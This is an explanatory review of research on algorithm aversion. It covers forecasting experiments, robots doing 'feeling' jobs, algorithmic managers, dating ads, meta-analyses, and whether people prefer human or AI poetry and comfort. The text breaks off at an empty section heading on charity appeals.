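# Why people dislike algorithms on emotional tasks, and whether creative writing counts as emotional work

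## What does it mean to be averse to an algorithm, and what makes a task emotional?

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human over machine judgment. Researchers use "algorithm" to mean any set of steps a computer follows to do a task, including both a formula that forecasts exam results and a language model that writes poetry. Since 2014, psychologists and marketing researchers have published experiments on when people reject such programs and when they welcome them. They often conclude that people resist algorithms more when a task seems to need feeling than when it seems to need calculation.

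Writing poetry seems to be an emotional task on which people are averse to algorithms. In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) asked 384 people whom they would trust more to write poetry, using a slider from 0 (a qualified human) to 100 (an algorithm). The average answer was 19.5. People were significantly more approving of algorithms as journalists than as poets, and Köbis and Mossink suggested that this may be because people see writing poetry as emotional work. That may be right, but the answers would look much the same if people expected machines to write bad poems, or thought a poem worthless unless somebody meant it.

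### Aversion in the narrow and the broad sense

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) popularized the term "algorithm aversion" in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five studies of forecasting. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read real past students' application data and forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Before any money was at stake, some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned after each one how far off it was. Others made 15 forecasts of their own and got the same feedback, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus, which paid a dollar for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the truth.

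Human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model on the student task, and 90–97% more on a second task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what participants had seen, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 people who saw both the model and a human perform, 610 saw the model do better. Even those 610 chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human. Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver who excuses their own choice of a slow route but stops trusting a GPS device after the same mistake. Pride in one's own judgment cannot fully explain the pattern, because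 it also appeared when the human alternative was a stranger.

Algorithm aversion in this narrow sense is a reaction to error. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) write in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people often fail to use algorithms "after learning that they are imperfect". In the control groups of their 2015 paper, people who had not seen the model fail tended to choose it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point this out in *Algorithm appreciation* and complain that later authors cite those studies as proof of a general distrust of machines. The complaint is fair, but the 2015 paper is easy to misread this way, because Dietvorst and colleagues use the term in the introduction for any preference for a human over a superior algorithm, while their experiments concern the effect of seeing mistakes.

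In the broad sense now common, a person is averse to an algorithm if she prefers a human for a task, or if she rates the same output lower because an algorithm made it. This holds even if she has never seen the algorithm err and it is no better than a human. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, sort the cases by performance. Avoiding an algorithm looks like a serious mistake when it outperforms people, may or may not be one when nobody knows which is better, and seems sensible when people do better. Poetry fits this scheme badly because there is no correct answer to check a poem against, as there is for a forecast of a student's percentile. A reader who prefers human poets is therefore not making the error that cost participants in the 2015 study their bonuses.

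Seeing an algorithm err, the cause of aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues identified, is also a poor explanation for dislike of machine poems. Most people who tell a researcher that a human should write the poetry have not just watched a program fail at it, and forecasting passenger numbers is very different from writing verse. Dietvorst and colleagues noted that a fair number of participants refused the model without having seen it err, which means that aversion has other causes too. Logg and colleagues found the opposite effect, which they named algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

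### Four contrasts that often pass for one

Köbis and Mossink took the idea of emotional work from research by the marketing scholars Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann, which they summarised as showing that people dislike algorithms for "emotional (vs. mechanical) tasks". But in *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarise their distinction as one between objective tasks, which involve quantifiable and measurable facts, and subjective tasks, which are open to interpretation and rest more on opinion or intuition. They add that people typically associate objective tasks with "cognitive" abilities and subjective tasks with "emotional" ones. This association turns a claim about whether a task has a measurable answer into a claim about whether it takes feeling.

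An emotional task, such as comforting a bereaved friend, is one that people believe requires feeling, or an understanding of feelings, to do well. A mechanical task, such as adding up a bill, is one that people believe can be done with rules, measurement or calculation. Both definitions depend on people's beliefs, which can change. Castelo and colleagues made choosing a romantic partner seem more objective just by describing it as something that benefits from quantification.

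Detecting emotion in a voice recording is an emotional task, but it has a checkable answer. A researcher can record actors who have been told to sound angry or afraid, then count how often a listener or a program names the right emotion. Castelo and colleagues call the task "seemingly subjective", which fits because it only seems to be a matter of opinion. Deciding whether a contract clause is reasonable is subjective but not emotional, since lawyers can argue over it for days without needing to feel anything.

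The contrast between feeling and thinking is about the mind of whoever does the work. Psychologists who study how people judge other minds distinguish agency, which is thinking and planning, from experience, which is feeling. According to Castelo and colleagues, people believe that humans and machines share logic but that machines lack emotion. A task can require mostly thinking without being mechanical. Plotting a detective story is nearly all thinking, since the writer has to work out who knew what and where to plant the clues, but few people would expect fixed rules to be enough. Understanding feelings also differs from having them. A confidence trickster can read a victim's loneliness accurately without sharing it. If people think poetry requires only an understanding of feelings, then the belief that machines feel nothing is a weaker reason to keep them from writing it.

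A last contrast, from consumer research, is whether the customer wants pleasure or practical use. *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them* (Longoni and Cian, 2020) reports experiments with over 3,000 participants. In one, people ate identical pieces of chocolate cake but were told that either an AI or a human chocolatier had chosen the ingredients. They rated the AI's cake as less tasty but healthier. Longoni and Cian attribute this to a widespread belief that AI is a more competent adviser than a human on practical qualities and a less competent one on sensory qualities. The same product can be judged on both kinds of quality, and the more buyers cared about the practical features of a winter coat, the more they wanted AI help in choosing it. When people wanted advice fitted to their own unique tastes, however, they preferred a human whichever kind of quality they cared about.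 Pleasure is still a poor guide to whether work is emotional, because people don't commission eulogies for pleasure, and they enjoy number puzzles that a simple program can generate by rule.

These distinctions matter because an experiment can vary two of them at once. In one study, Castelo and colleagues asked people to rely on an algorithm to forecast a stock index, and described the task either as depending on objective numerical indicators or as driven by feelings and intuition. The second description makes the forecast sound both less measurable and more emotional. If people then trust the algorithm less, the researcher cannot tell which change caused this. The problem is worse when comparing poems with news reports, because a love poem is emotional, open to interpretation and read for pleasure, whereas a report of yesterday's share prices is none of these.

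### Separating the text from its label

Suppose a researcher asks 200 readers to rate the same short poem about a grandmother's kitchen from 1 to 7. She tells a randomly chosen half of them that a human poet wrote it and the other half that an AI did. The readers who think a human wrote it give it 5.2 on average, and those who think an AI wrote it give it 4.6. This is a label experiment, and the gap of 0.6 is the label penalty. The quality of the writing cannot explain the gap, because both groups read the same poem and were assigned at random.

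People who say they would trust a human rather than a machine to write a poem may dislike the idea of a machine poet, or they may just expect its poem to be worse. Researchers can't tell which from a single slider rating, but they can separate the two with a label experiment. A label experiment doesn't measure how poems by AI differ from poems by people, though. That requires blind ratings, in which readers judge both kinds of poem without being told who or what wrote them.

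Logg and colleagues asked people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. They described it either as the average estimate of earlier participants or as the output of an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged those estimates. Researchers have since applied this design widely to creative work. Messingschlager and Appel (2023), in *Mind ascribed to AI and the appreciation of AI-generated art*, note that several studies found people rated the same piece lower when it was introduced as made by an AI.

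A lower rating for the poem labelled as AI-written could mean that the AI label lowered ratings or that the human label raised them. To help tell which, the researcher with the kitchen poem could add a third group of readers and tell them nothing about the author. A rating of 5.2 from this group would suggest that the AI label lowered ratings, while 4.6 would suggest that the human label raised them. The test is imperfect, because readers told nothing about the author may well assume a human wrote the poem. Morewedge (2022), in *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion*, argues for the second explanation in many cases, attributing much of what is called algorithm aversion to a bias in favour of oneself and other people.

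What people say they prefer (their stated preference) can also differ from what they choose or pay for (their revealed preference). Köbis and Mossink measured both in the same people. Besides moving the slider, participants read ten pairs of poems, each with one poem by a professional poet and one by the language model GPT-2, and picked a favourite from each pair. They picked the human poem 64.9% of the time. The correlation between a person's slider answer and their picks was only 0.13, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Participants who knew which poem was human chose it no more often than those who did not (6.4 and 6.5 times out of ten). So in this case the preference for human poems seems to have come from the texts, even though the same people said they would rather have human poets.

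### Moderators and mediators

Suppose the researcher repeats her experiment with a rainfall report as well as the kitchen poem. If the AI label lowers the poem's score by 0.6 points and the report's by only 0.1, then the kind of text is a moderator, a condition that makes an effect larger or smaller. Readers' traits can be moderators too. Messingschlager and Appel (2022), in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, tested whether openness, affinity for technology or attitude towards AI changed how people responded to a story's stated author, and found that none did.

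A mediator is a belief or reaction through which an effect is thought to occur. The researcher might suspect that the AI label makes the kitchen poem seem insincere, and that readers like it less for that reason. So she also asks them to rate its perceived authenticity, meaning how much it seems to be a sincere expression of its author. Suppose the AI label lowers that rating by one point and, among readers who saw the same label, each additional point of authenticity goes with 0.4 more points of liking. Authenticity would then account for 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 points of the 0.6-point penalty, and something else would account for the other 0.2.

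Dietvorst and colleagues did this kind of calculation in 2015. In their first study, people who had not watched the model rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5, and people who had watched it at 2.5 to 2.6. That loss of confidence statistically accounted for part of the effect of watching the model on their bets. The researchers did not detect a similar role for confidence in the human forecaster.

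Mediation analysis provides weaker evidence than the label penalty itself. Researchers randomly assign the label each reader sees, but they can't randomly assign how sincere the reader finds the poem. Readers who disliked the poem for some other reason may call it insincere afterwards, and the analysis would give the same result.

The suggestion that people dislike machine poems because poetry is emotional work therefore contains two claims. The first is that the label penalty should grow as a text seems to demand more feeling, which would make perceived emotional demand a moderator. The second is that the penalty should grow because readers believe machines cannot feel, which would make that belief a mediator. The first claim could be true and the second false if, for example, readers of a love poem care mainly that somebody took the trouble to write it.

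## Which experiments showed that people resist machines more on emotional tasks?

Most of the early evidence that people resist machines more on emotional tasks comes from three papers, published in 2014, 2018 and 2019. Their participants considered robots that take people's jobs, algorithms that manage workers, and algorithms that give advice on money and love. None of the participants judged a machine's poem, so using these papers to explain why people dislike machine poetry requires assuming that people react to it in the same way.

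### Thinking jobs and feeling jobs

*Botsourcing and Outsourcing* (Waytz and Norton, 2014) is about "botsourcing", a coined term for replacing human workers with robots. Waytz and Norton started from the two capacities by which people judge minds, agency and experience. They expected workers to be more bothered by robots taking over emotional work, because that would imply that humans aren't needed even for traditionally human jobs. They cite earlier research in which people associated words like "organized" with robots and businesspeople, and words like "sociable" with animals and artists.

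Waytz and Norton recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first experiment, 103 workers answered questions about robots replacing them on the site. The instructions divided the site's tasks into thinking tasks, which require analytical reasoning and "the ability to be rational", and feeling tasks, which require emotional evaluation and "the ability to be emotional". For each type, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that giving it to robots was a good idea, concerned them, disturbed them a great deal, and posed a threat to them. The researchers reversed the scores for the three negative items and averaged all four into a comfort score, which was 3.17 for thinking tasks and 2.57 for feeling tasks. They report an effect size of 1.06, which would be large, but the 0.6-point gap is a little under half a standard deviation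 of the ratings.

Each participant in the first experiment had rated both types of task, and may have guessed from the contrast what the researchers hoped to find. So Waytz and Norton ran a second experiment in which each of 266 workers read about only one type. The workers rated whether giving those tasks to robots would be effective, a great idea and unwise. Their comfort with it averaged 2.39 for thinking tasks and 1.75 for feeling tasks.

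Waytz and Norton overstate how well this experiment held the work constant while changing only its description. The site's tasks range from evaluating advertising to listing compositions by Bach, and a worker who reads about "feeling" tasks may picture different ones from one who reads about "thinking" tasks.

Their third experiment avoids this problem by naming the jobs. Fifty-four people read about a heart surgeon, a maths teacher, a computer programmer, an accountant, a reference librarian and a translator. For 29 of them, the descriptions of the surgeon, programmer and librarian emphasised emotion, and those of the other three emphasised thought. The remaining 25 read the reverse. Participants rated how much thought and how much feeling each job required, and how comfortable they would be with robots replacing humans in it. Comfort averaged 4.01 for jobs described in terms of thought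 and 3.34 for jobs described in terms of feeling. Since every job appeared in both versions, the jobs themselves cannot explain the difference.

People also rated how much feeling and thought each job required. Jobs described in terms of feeling scored 4.73 for feeling, against 3.99 for the others. The scores for thought were much closer, at 6.04 and 6.22. People still believed that a surgeon whose job was described in terms of feeling had to think hard, so they are unlikely to have turned against the robot because the job seemed to need less thinking.

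Waytz and Norton also tested whether perceived feeling mediated the effect of job descriptions on comfort with robots. Participants who read about an emotional surgeon, programmer and librarian were 0.41 points less comfortable with robots in those jobs than in the other three. Participants who read the reverse descriptions were 0.96 points more comfortable. The descriptions therefore shifted comfort by 1.37 points. They also shifted perceived feeling by 1.51 points, and each extra point of feeling was associated with 0.53 points less comfort, so feeling accounts for 1.51 × 0.53 = 0.80 of the 1.37 points. The remaining 0.57 points were not statistically significant, but with 54 participants, that is weak evidence that the descriptions had no other effect. As in any mediation analysis, the discomfort may also have shaped the ratings of feeling, rather than the reverse.

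The midpoint on all these scales is 4, and only one of the six averages in the three experiments reached it. People were uncomfortable, or at best neutral, about robots doing either thinking or feeling work, and they were more uncomfortable about feeling work. In the first two experiments they were also thinking about their own income, which is a reason to oppose a robot at any task. Köbis and Mossink found low trust in algorithms as poets, but that result alone could also reflect a general reluctance to use machines, so only the comparison with journalism bears on emotional work.

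### Workers who seem like robots

Two further experiments in the 2014 paper varied how emotional the robot looked. The last experiment involved no machines. Waytz and Norton asked Americans to imagine being chief executives who had to outsource jobs to other countries. Participants rated how "robotic" (mechanistic, rigid and programmatic) the average citizen of each of two countries was. They then rated which jobs they would rather give each country, on a scale from 1 (thinking jobs) to 7 (feeling jobs). Between 164 and 167 people answered about each pair of countries.

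| Country | How robotic its citizens seem (1–7) | Preferred jobs (1 = thinking, 7 = feeling) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1.74 | 4.95 |
| China | 4.05 | 2.69 |
| Spain | 2.14 | 4.98 |
| Germany | 3.20 | 2.65 |
| Ireland | 2.05 | 4.57 |
| England | 2.76 | 3.36 |

These ratings reflect American stereotypes, and they show that people match jobs to stereotypes of workers even when the workers are human, so the pattern doesn't require a special hostility to machines. In all three pairs, Waytz and Norton found that how robotic a nationality seemed explained only part of the preference. Participants thought Germans much less robotic than Chinese people, yet they were just as inclined to send Germany thinking jobs. Waytz and Norton had picked Spain and Germany because earlier research found that people see the Spanish as warm but less competent and Germans as competent but less warm, and those beliefs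 may affect the choice directly.

Waytz and Norton also told participants to think about how effective each country's workers would be, so this question measured who participants thought would do the job well, whereas the first experiment measured mostly whether the idea disturbed them. They acknowledge this difference and leave it to later research to separate the two. The difference matters for poetry because a good machine poem may win over a reader who expected clumsy verse, but not one who finds the idea disturbing.

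### When the boss is an algorithm

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, asked how people react when an algorithm manages workers. She ran the experiment in September 2016, also on Mechanical Turk, and kept 228 of 321 respondents after removing those who failed attention checks, rushed or were otherwise ineligible. Each read one of four short scenarios, in which either a manager or an algorithm made the decision:

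- In a factory, Chris is assigned a machine component to check, based on data about how often parts have broken down.
- In a coffee shop, Riley is called in to work at a few hours' notice because customer numbers are rising.
- At a technology company, Alex applies for an engineering job and the decision-maker picks the top candidates from thousands of applications.
- At a call centre, Jayln's performance is evaluated from the content and tone of past calls with customers.

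Lee classed the factory and coffee shop decisions as needing "mechanical" skills, such as processing quantitative data, and the hiring and evaluation decisions as needing "human" skills, such as subjective judgment and emotional capability. To check this classification, she asked 21 other people whether algorithms or human managers would do each task better, on a scale where 1 meant algorithms, 2 meant equally well and 3 meant human managers. The average ratings were 1.4 for assigning factory work, 1.65 for scheduling, 2.5 for hiring and 2.9 for evaluating calls.

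Participants in the main experiment rated how fair the decision was to the worker and how much they trusted the decision-maker to make good decisions. They also rated how happy, joyful, proud, disappointed, angry and frustrated the worker would feel. Lee combined these six ratings into one score, where higher means more positive emotion. All three measures run from 1 to 7.

| Decision | Fairness: manager / algorithm | Trust: manager / algorithm | Emotion: manager / algorithm |
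|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning factory work | 6.21 / 5.90 | 5.33 / 5.52 | 4.70 / 4.61 |
| Scheduling a shift | 3.96 / 3.61 | 3.66 / 3.29 | 3.07 / 2.86 |
| Choosing job candidates | 5.78 / 4.20 | 5.37 / 3.55 | 4.55 / 3.75 |
| Evaluating calls | 6.11 / 3.39 | 5.00 / 2.48 | 4.39 / 3.23 |

The algorithm did significantly worse than the manager on every measure for hiring and evaluation, but on none for factory work and scheduling. This partly surprised Lee, who had predicted that people would find algorithms fairer on the human tasks, where a manager has more room for favouritism, and that algorithms would provoke weaker emotions on all four tasks. A minority of participants praised the algorithm for being free of bias.

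Lee describes managers and algorithms as equally fair on the mechanical tasks, but her data don't support a claim that strong. Only about 28 people saw each version of each scenario. For scheduling, the standard errors are compatible with a true gap in fairness of just over one point in the manager's favour. Many participants also objected to the short notice regardless of who gave it, which may have hidden a difference between manager and algorithm.

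The written explanations are more informative about why people disliked the algorithm. On hiring, many said it would lack intuition, search for keywords or miss qualities that are hard to quantify. On evaluation, they doubted that a computer could judge tone of voice or human interaction, and worried that a few errors would lower a good worker's score. Others found the idea demeaning, including one who wrote that Alex "would feel like a machine being chosen by a machine".

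That comment suggests another explanation for Lee's results. Both of her human tasks involve judging a person, while both mechanical tasks involve only assigning work. If people dislike being judged by machines, they will object to the algorithm in the same scenarios where Lee found objections, whether or not the judgment requires feeling. Lee took the scenarios from real workplaces and says she could not fully control how the tasks differed. Reading a poem does not involve being judged, so this objection would not apply to poetry.

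The result for trust is also partly circular. In the pilot, tasks were classed as human if people thought humans would do them better, and the main experiment then found that people trusted humans more to do them well. The results for fairness and emotion are less circular, since a worker can accept a competent decision and still resent that an algorithm made it. The split between mechanical and human tasks also depends on what people in 2016 believed algorithms could do. Lee expected that split to change, noting that speech recognition was once something only humans could do.

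### Advice on love and money

Castelo and colleagues looked at a wider range of tasks in six experiments with over 56,000 participants. People rated data analysis and giving directions as very objective and considered algorithms better than human experts at both. They considered human experts better at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

Comparing tasks this way cannot isolate the effect of objectivity. Castelo and colleagues found that people also trust algorithms more on tasks they are used to algorithms doing, and less when mistakes would be serious. Most smartphone users have followed their phone's directions many times, and a wrong turn delays them by a few minutes. Choosing a partner is less objective, but people are also less used to software doing it, and a mistake matters far more.

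To test whether the pattern affected behaviour, Castelo and colleagues ran four Facebook advertisements offering dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people who saw the human ad clicked on it, compared with 0.5% for the algorithm ad. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%. The human dating ad had the highest click rate of the four, so a lack of interest in dating advice does not explain the algorithm's low rate.

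Clicks are closer to revealed preference than the ratings that participants gave in Waytz and Norton's and Lee's studies. But a click takes almost no effort, and it does not show that anyone would pay for the advice or follow it.

A more serious problem is that the ad-testing tools of Facebook and Google do not truly assign ads at random, though researchers often use them as if they did. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) explain this in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, a review of 133 published studies that used these tools. A platform's targeting software helps decide who sees each ad, so a difference in clicks may come from the audience as much as from the ad. Moakler, Gordon and Hill (2025) examined 181,890 such tests and found clear imbalances between the audiences of competing ads. Facebook may therefore have shown the ad for the human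 dating adviser to people who were readier to click on anything about dating. A fourfold gap is large and probably reflects some real preference, but its size is not a reliable measure of how much people prefer human dating advisers.

In a separate test, described in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Castelo and colleagues tried to make dating advice seem more objective. They ran two ads for advice from an algorithm. One mentioned only the algorithm, and the other added that "objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose who to date". More people clicked on the second ad. The audience problem applies here too, but Castelo and colleagues report similar results outside advertising. People considered an algorithm's recommendations of films and romantic partners more reliable when the description stressed how much quantitative analysis could help.

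Showing people that the algorithm performed better reduced their resistance less reliably. On tasks that seemed subjective, participants were less likely to believe that an algorithm was superior, even when they had evidence of it, possibly because people who think there is no right answer about whom to date also doubt that anyone could measure who gives better advice. The same doubt would apply at least as strongly to poetry.

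### Are these findings about emotion?

None of the three papers tested the contrast between emotional and mechanical tasks, which is what Köbis and Mossink cited Castelo and colleagues for. Waytz and Norton compared feeling with thinking, and their participants thought that even the jobs described as emotional required a lot of thought. Lee compared mechanical skills with human skills, which included intuition, subjective judgment and social understanding as well as emotion. Castelo and colleagues varied how objective a task seemed.

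Picking engineers from a pile of applications is subjective but not obviously emotional. Lee's participants thought humans would do it better, but their objections to the algorithm are hard to count as evidence about emotion. The call centre is a better case because judging a caller's tone requires an understanding of emotion. It also produced the largest gaps between manager and algorithm (2.72 points in fairness, against 1.58 for hiring), which could be a sign that emotion adds to the resistance. But Jayln already has a job to lose and Alex does not, which might also make an algorithm's decision seem worse.

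To separate emotion from subjectivity, an experiment would need tasks that differ in one but not the other. Naming the emotion in an actor's voice and comforting a bereaved friend both involve feelings, but only the first has a checkable answer. Adding up a bill also has a checkable answer, while judging whether a contract clause is reasonable does not, and neither task involves feelings. If people resisted machines equally on the two emotional tasks and did not resist them on the other two, emotion would be the better explanation. None of the three papers includes a comparison like this.

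The existing results suggest that both measurability and feeling may matter. The ad that praised quantifiable data seems to have made people more willing to consult an algorithm, though it presumably did not convince them that love has nothing to do with feelings. This suggests that measurability matters. Waytz and Norton's descriptions of six jobs made people think each job required more feeling and made them less comfortable with robots, which suggests that feeling matters too. But they did not ask whether the work of a librarian described as emotional also seemed harder to measure.

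A simpler explanation would be that people want the work to go to whoever they expect to do it better. This fits Lee's pilot, her measure of trust, and the outsourcing experiment's question about effectiveness. It is also close to Castelo and colleagues' explanation that people assume algorithms will be less effective at tasks humans approach with intuition or emotion. It fits less well with the workers who said that robots doing feeling tasks disturbed them, or the participants who found it degrading for a machine to evaluate a person, since neither complaint depends on the machine doing the job badly.

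The papers show that people accept machines less readily for work they associate with human abilities than for other work, whether the machine is a replacement, a manager or an adviser. Waytz and Norton's experiments most directly support the narrower claim that the ability in question is feeling, but only the one with 54 participants kept the jobs the same. Their paper would have supported Köbis and Mossink's suggestion better than the one Köbis and Mossink cited. Even so, feeling, measurability and expected quality could each explain why people approve of algorithms less as poets than as journalists.

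## Does the pattern hold across studies, and now that people turn to AI for comfort?

Some experiments found no resistance to algorithms, even on questions about love. Logg and colleagues scored how far people moved towards a piece of advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. For example, someone who guessed that a person in a photograph weighed 143 pounds, read the advice of 163 and changed the guess to 152 would score 0.45, having moved 9 of the 20 pounds. The average score was 0.45 among people who thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people.

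Logg and colleagues also tried tasks they considered more subjective than guessing a weight. In one, 215 people forecast where ten songs would place on the pop chart. In another, 286 people played matchmaker. They read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted from 1 to 100 how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find the date and how much they would enjoy dinner together. People again moved further towards the same advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, with scores of 0.37 against 0.21 for the songs and 0.38 against 0.26 for the dates. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the matchmaking result, the researchers expected the opposite.

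The song task is only partly subjective and hardly emotional. A song's popularity depends on taste, but its chart position is a fact, and predicting it takes no feeling. The matchmaking task is more emotional, because predicting whom Julia will like requires an understanding of feelings. Still, participants were making numerical estimates of a stranger's reactions, not arranging dates for themselves. The result is evidence against the idea that people resist algorithms whenever a task concerns feelings, but it doesn't show how they react when they want an adviser to care about them.

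The human advisers in the matchmaking task were also laypeople. Their advice came from 48 earlier participants, whereas Castelo and colleagues had compared algorithms with human experts. People may trust an algorithm more than a crowd of strangers but less than a professional matchmaker.

### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Because the studies use different scales, researchers convert each result into Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. A negative d here means people responded better to the human.

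*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found an average effect of −0.21, which indicates slight aversion. But the effect varies widely. In a new study, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.20 (very strong aversion) and 0.78 (strong appreciation) (full results online, under *Descriptive Statistics*).

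Subjectivity explained little of this variation. The average effect was −0.26 for subjective tasks and −0.19 for objective ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 69 of the effects came from subjective tasks, so the analysis could have missed a modest difference. Zehnle and colleagues did not code how emotional the tasks were, so the nearest substitute is the field in which people would use the AI. Aversion was stronger in social welfare (−0.40) than in operations and management (−0.12), as one would expect if emotion mattered. But it was just as strong in law and public safety (−0.45), where fear of serious mistakes is at least as good an explanation.

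Whether the human alternative was an expert mattered more. Aversion averaged −0.27 when the alternative was an expert and 0.01 when it was not, which fits the difference between the two sets of dating results.

Zehnle and colleagues also separated people's feelings about AI (−0.31) from their judgments of qualities such as its competence (−0.11). In studies from 2020 onwards, the average for judgments was 0.02, which is almost no aversion, while the averages for feelings and behaviour were still −0.17 and −0.19. These averages come from partly different studies, so they are only roughly comparable. But if people now consider AI about as competent as a human and still like it less, low expectations can't be the only reason for the dislike.

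Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, likewise found a small and shrinking reluctance to accept AI across 287 effects covering more than 119,000 people. They coded whether tasks involved moral judgment, private information or risks to society, and whether the user was a professional or a consumer, but they did not code emotion either.

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) mainly tested a different theory, using 442 effects from 163 studies. The theory is that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not need tailoring to an individual. MIT Sloan's summary of the research gives forecasting a product's sales as one such task. With eight outliers removed, the average effect was 0.27 when both conditions held, and between −0.36 and −0.47 when at least one did not.

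For a supplementary analysis, Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate how far each of 93 decision contexts involved emotions, from 1 to 6. They then sorted the effects by this rating and by how capable AI seemed in each context:

| How capable AI seems | Less emotional contexts | More emotional contexts |
|---|---|---|
| More capable | 0.07 (83 effects) | 0.18 (50 effects) |
| Less capable | −0.53 (87 effects) | −0.50 (194 effects) |

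Emotion made almost no difference among contexts where AI seemed similarly capable. This is the most direct pooled evidence against the idea that people resist machines on emotional tasks because the tasks are emotional.

The number of effects in each cell complicates that conclusion. AI seemed less capable in 194 of the 244 effects (80%) from more emotional contexts, compared with 51% of those from less emotional contexts. Ignoring capability and weighting each cell by its number of effects gives a rough average of −0.36 for the more emotional contexts and −0.24 for the others. So people may well be more averse to machines on emotional tasks, but mostly because they expect machines to be bad at them.

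The coders' question was also broad, because a context can involve emotions without requiring any from the person doing the work. A patient waiting for the results of a cancer scan may be terrified, but reading the scan means recognising patterns. Qin and colleagues came closer to isolating emotional tasks when they looked at contexts that involved a lot of emotion and little logical reasoning. They found no aversion there (0.03), but the group had only 13 samples, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.40.

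Every article in this meta-analysis dates from 2022 or earlier. Several are about machine-written news, but no title mentions poetry or fiction.

### Comfort from a machine

Comforting someone is one of the most emotional tasks, and chatbots now do it fluently. If people resist machines because a task calls for feeling, they should resist comfort from chatbots.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four studies with 556 participants in total. In the first, 54 people read ten short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from ChatGPT. The readers did not know which was which. The human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten writers, as ranked by graduate students and research assistants. Readers still rated ChatGPT's replies as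 more compassionate and preferred them. The result was the same when the human replies came from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

In three of the studies, some or all participants were told which replies came from AI, and the AI replies still did better. But the crisis volunteers were trained for telephone calls, which may not make people good at writing. The judges were also bystanders, and someone in distress may care more about who is replying.

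Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested this with recipients. Participants wrote about a complex situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI, according to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). AI replies made them feel more heard, understood and connected to the responder, but people rated replies lower when they were labelled as AI. Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that people felt equally heard by AI and humans when the labels were accurate, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

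Rubin and colleagues (2025) tested how labels affect people's reactions to AI-written replies. Wenger and colleagues report that people found the replies labelled as human more empathetic, but that this effect shrank the more they suspected the supposed human of using AI to edit the reply.

To tell whether emotion causes the AI label penalty on comforting messages, we need to know whether unemotional messages suffer the same penalty. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that readers rated medical advice as more empathic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) when the label named a human author rather than an AI. The label made no difference to how easy they found the advice to understand. If the AI label worked mainly by reminding readers that machines don't feel, we would expect it to lower empathy ratings more than reliability ratings.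 It lowered both by about the same amount, though readers who distrust a piece of advice may rate it lower on every quality that isn't plain from the wording.

People can also find an artificial conversation partner as empathetic as a human one but like it less. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which artificial partners performed as well as human ones. People rated the two about equally on qualities such as rapport and empathy, but they found the artificial partners less likeable and treated them less generously, for example by giving them less money in games where one player decides how to split a sum.

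### Whom people choose

Wenger and colleagues let people choose whether to turn to a human or an AI, which none of these ratings show. In their first study, 152 participants imagined themselves in 20 painful situations. In one, they go to tell their father how much they care about him and find that he has died in his sleep. For each situation, participants picked from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and received a reply that really came from that source. Undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies, and ChatGPT had written the AI replies.

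Participants chose the human deck significantly more often, yet they rated the AI replies higher when they did choose them. Wenger and colleagues found the same pattern overall in the later studies, which used student participants, better human replies (some from crisis responders) and, in the last study, people's own experiences.

The choices are stronger evidence than the ratings. People rated only the replies they had asked for, so AI's high ratings may partly reflect the goodwill of those who picked it. The choices had small but real consequences because they determined what people read next. In the first study, people also had 20 chances to find out which deck they liked reading.

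This is nearly the reverse of what Köbis and Mossink found with poems, where the preference for human work seemed to come from the texts themselves. With comforting replies, people still choose the human even though the machine's replies are better. Expected quality alone can't easily explain this, unless people failed to learn from the replies they read. They may want something from a human comforter that better wording can't provide, such as knowing that somebody cares.

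Wenger and colleagues did not offer the same choice for an unemotional task, though. People might also pick a "HUMAN" deck for gardening tips. The study therefore shows that people prefer comfort from humans, but not that this preference is stronger than it is for other tasks.

### Economic questions and charity appeals

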